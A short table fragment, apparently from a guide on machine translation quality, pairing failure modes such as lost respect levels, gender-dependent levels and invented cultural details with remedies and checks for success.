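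| Lost respect level | Ask the writer which level to use. If men and women get different levels, fine-tune on pairs that use the same one for both. | Speakers accept the level in whole conversations, and changing only the person's gender doesn't change it. |
| Invented cultural detail | Use a stronger model or supply dictionary entries, and have a bilingual reader check the output. | Reviewers find fewer details with no basis in the source, including in translations that are otherwise correct. |
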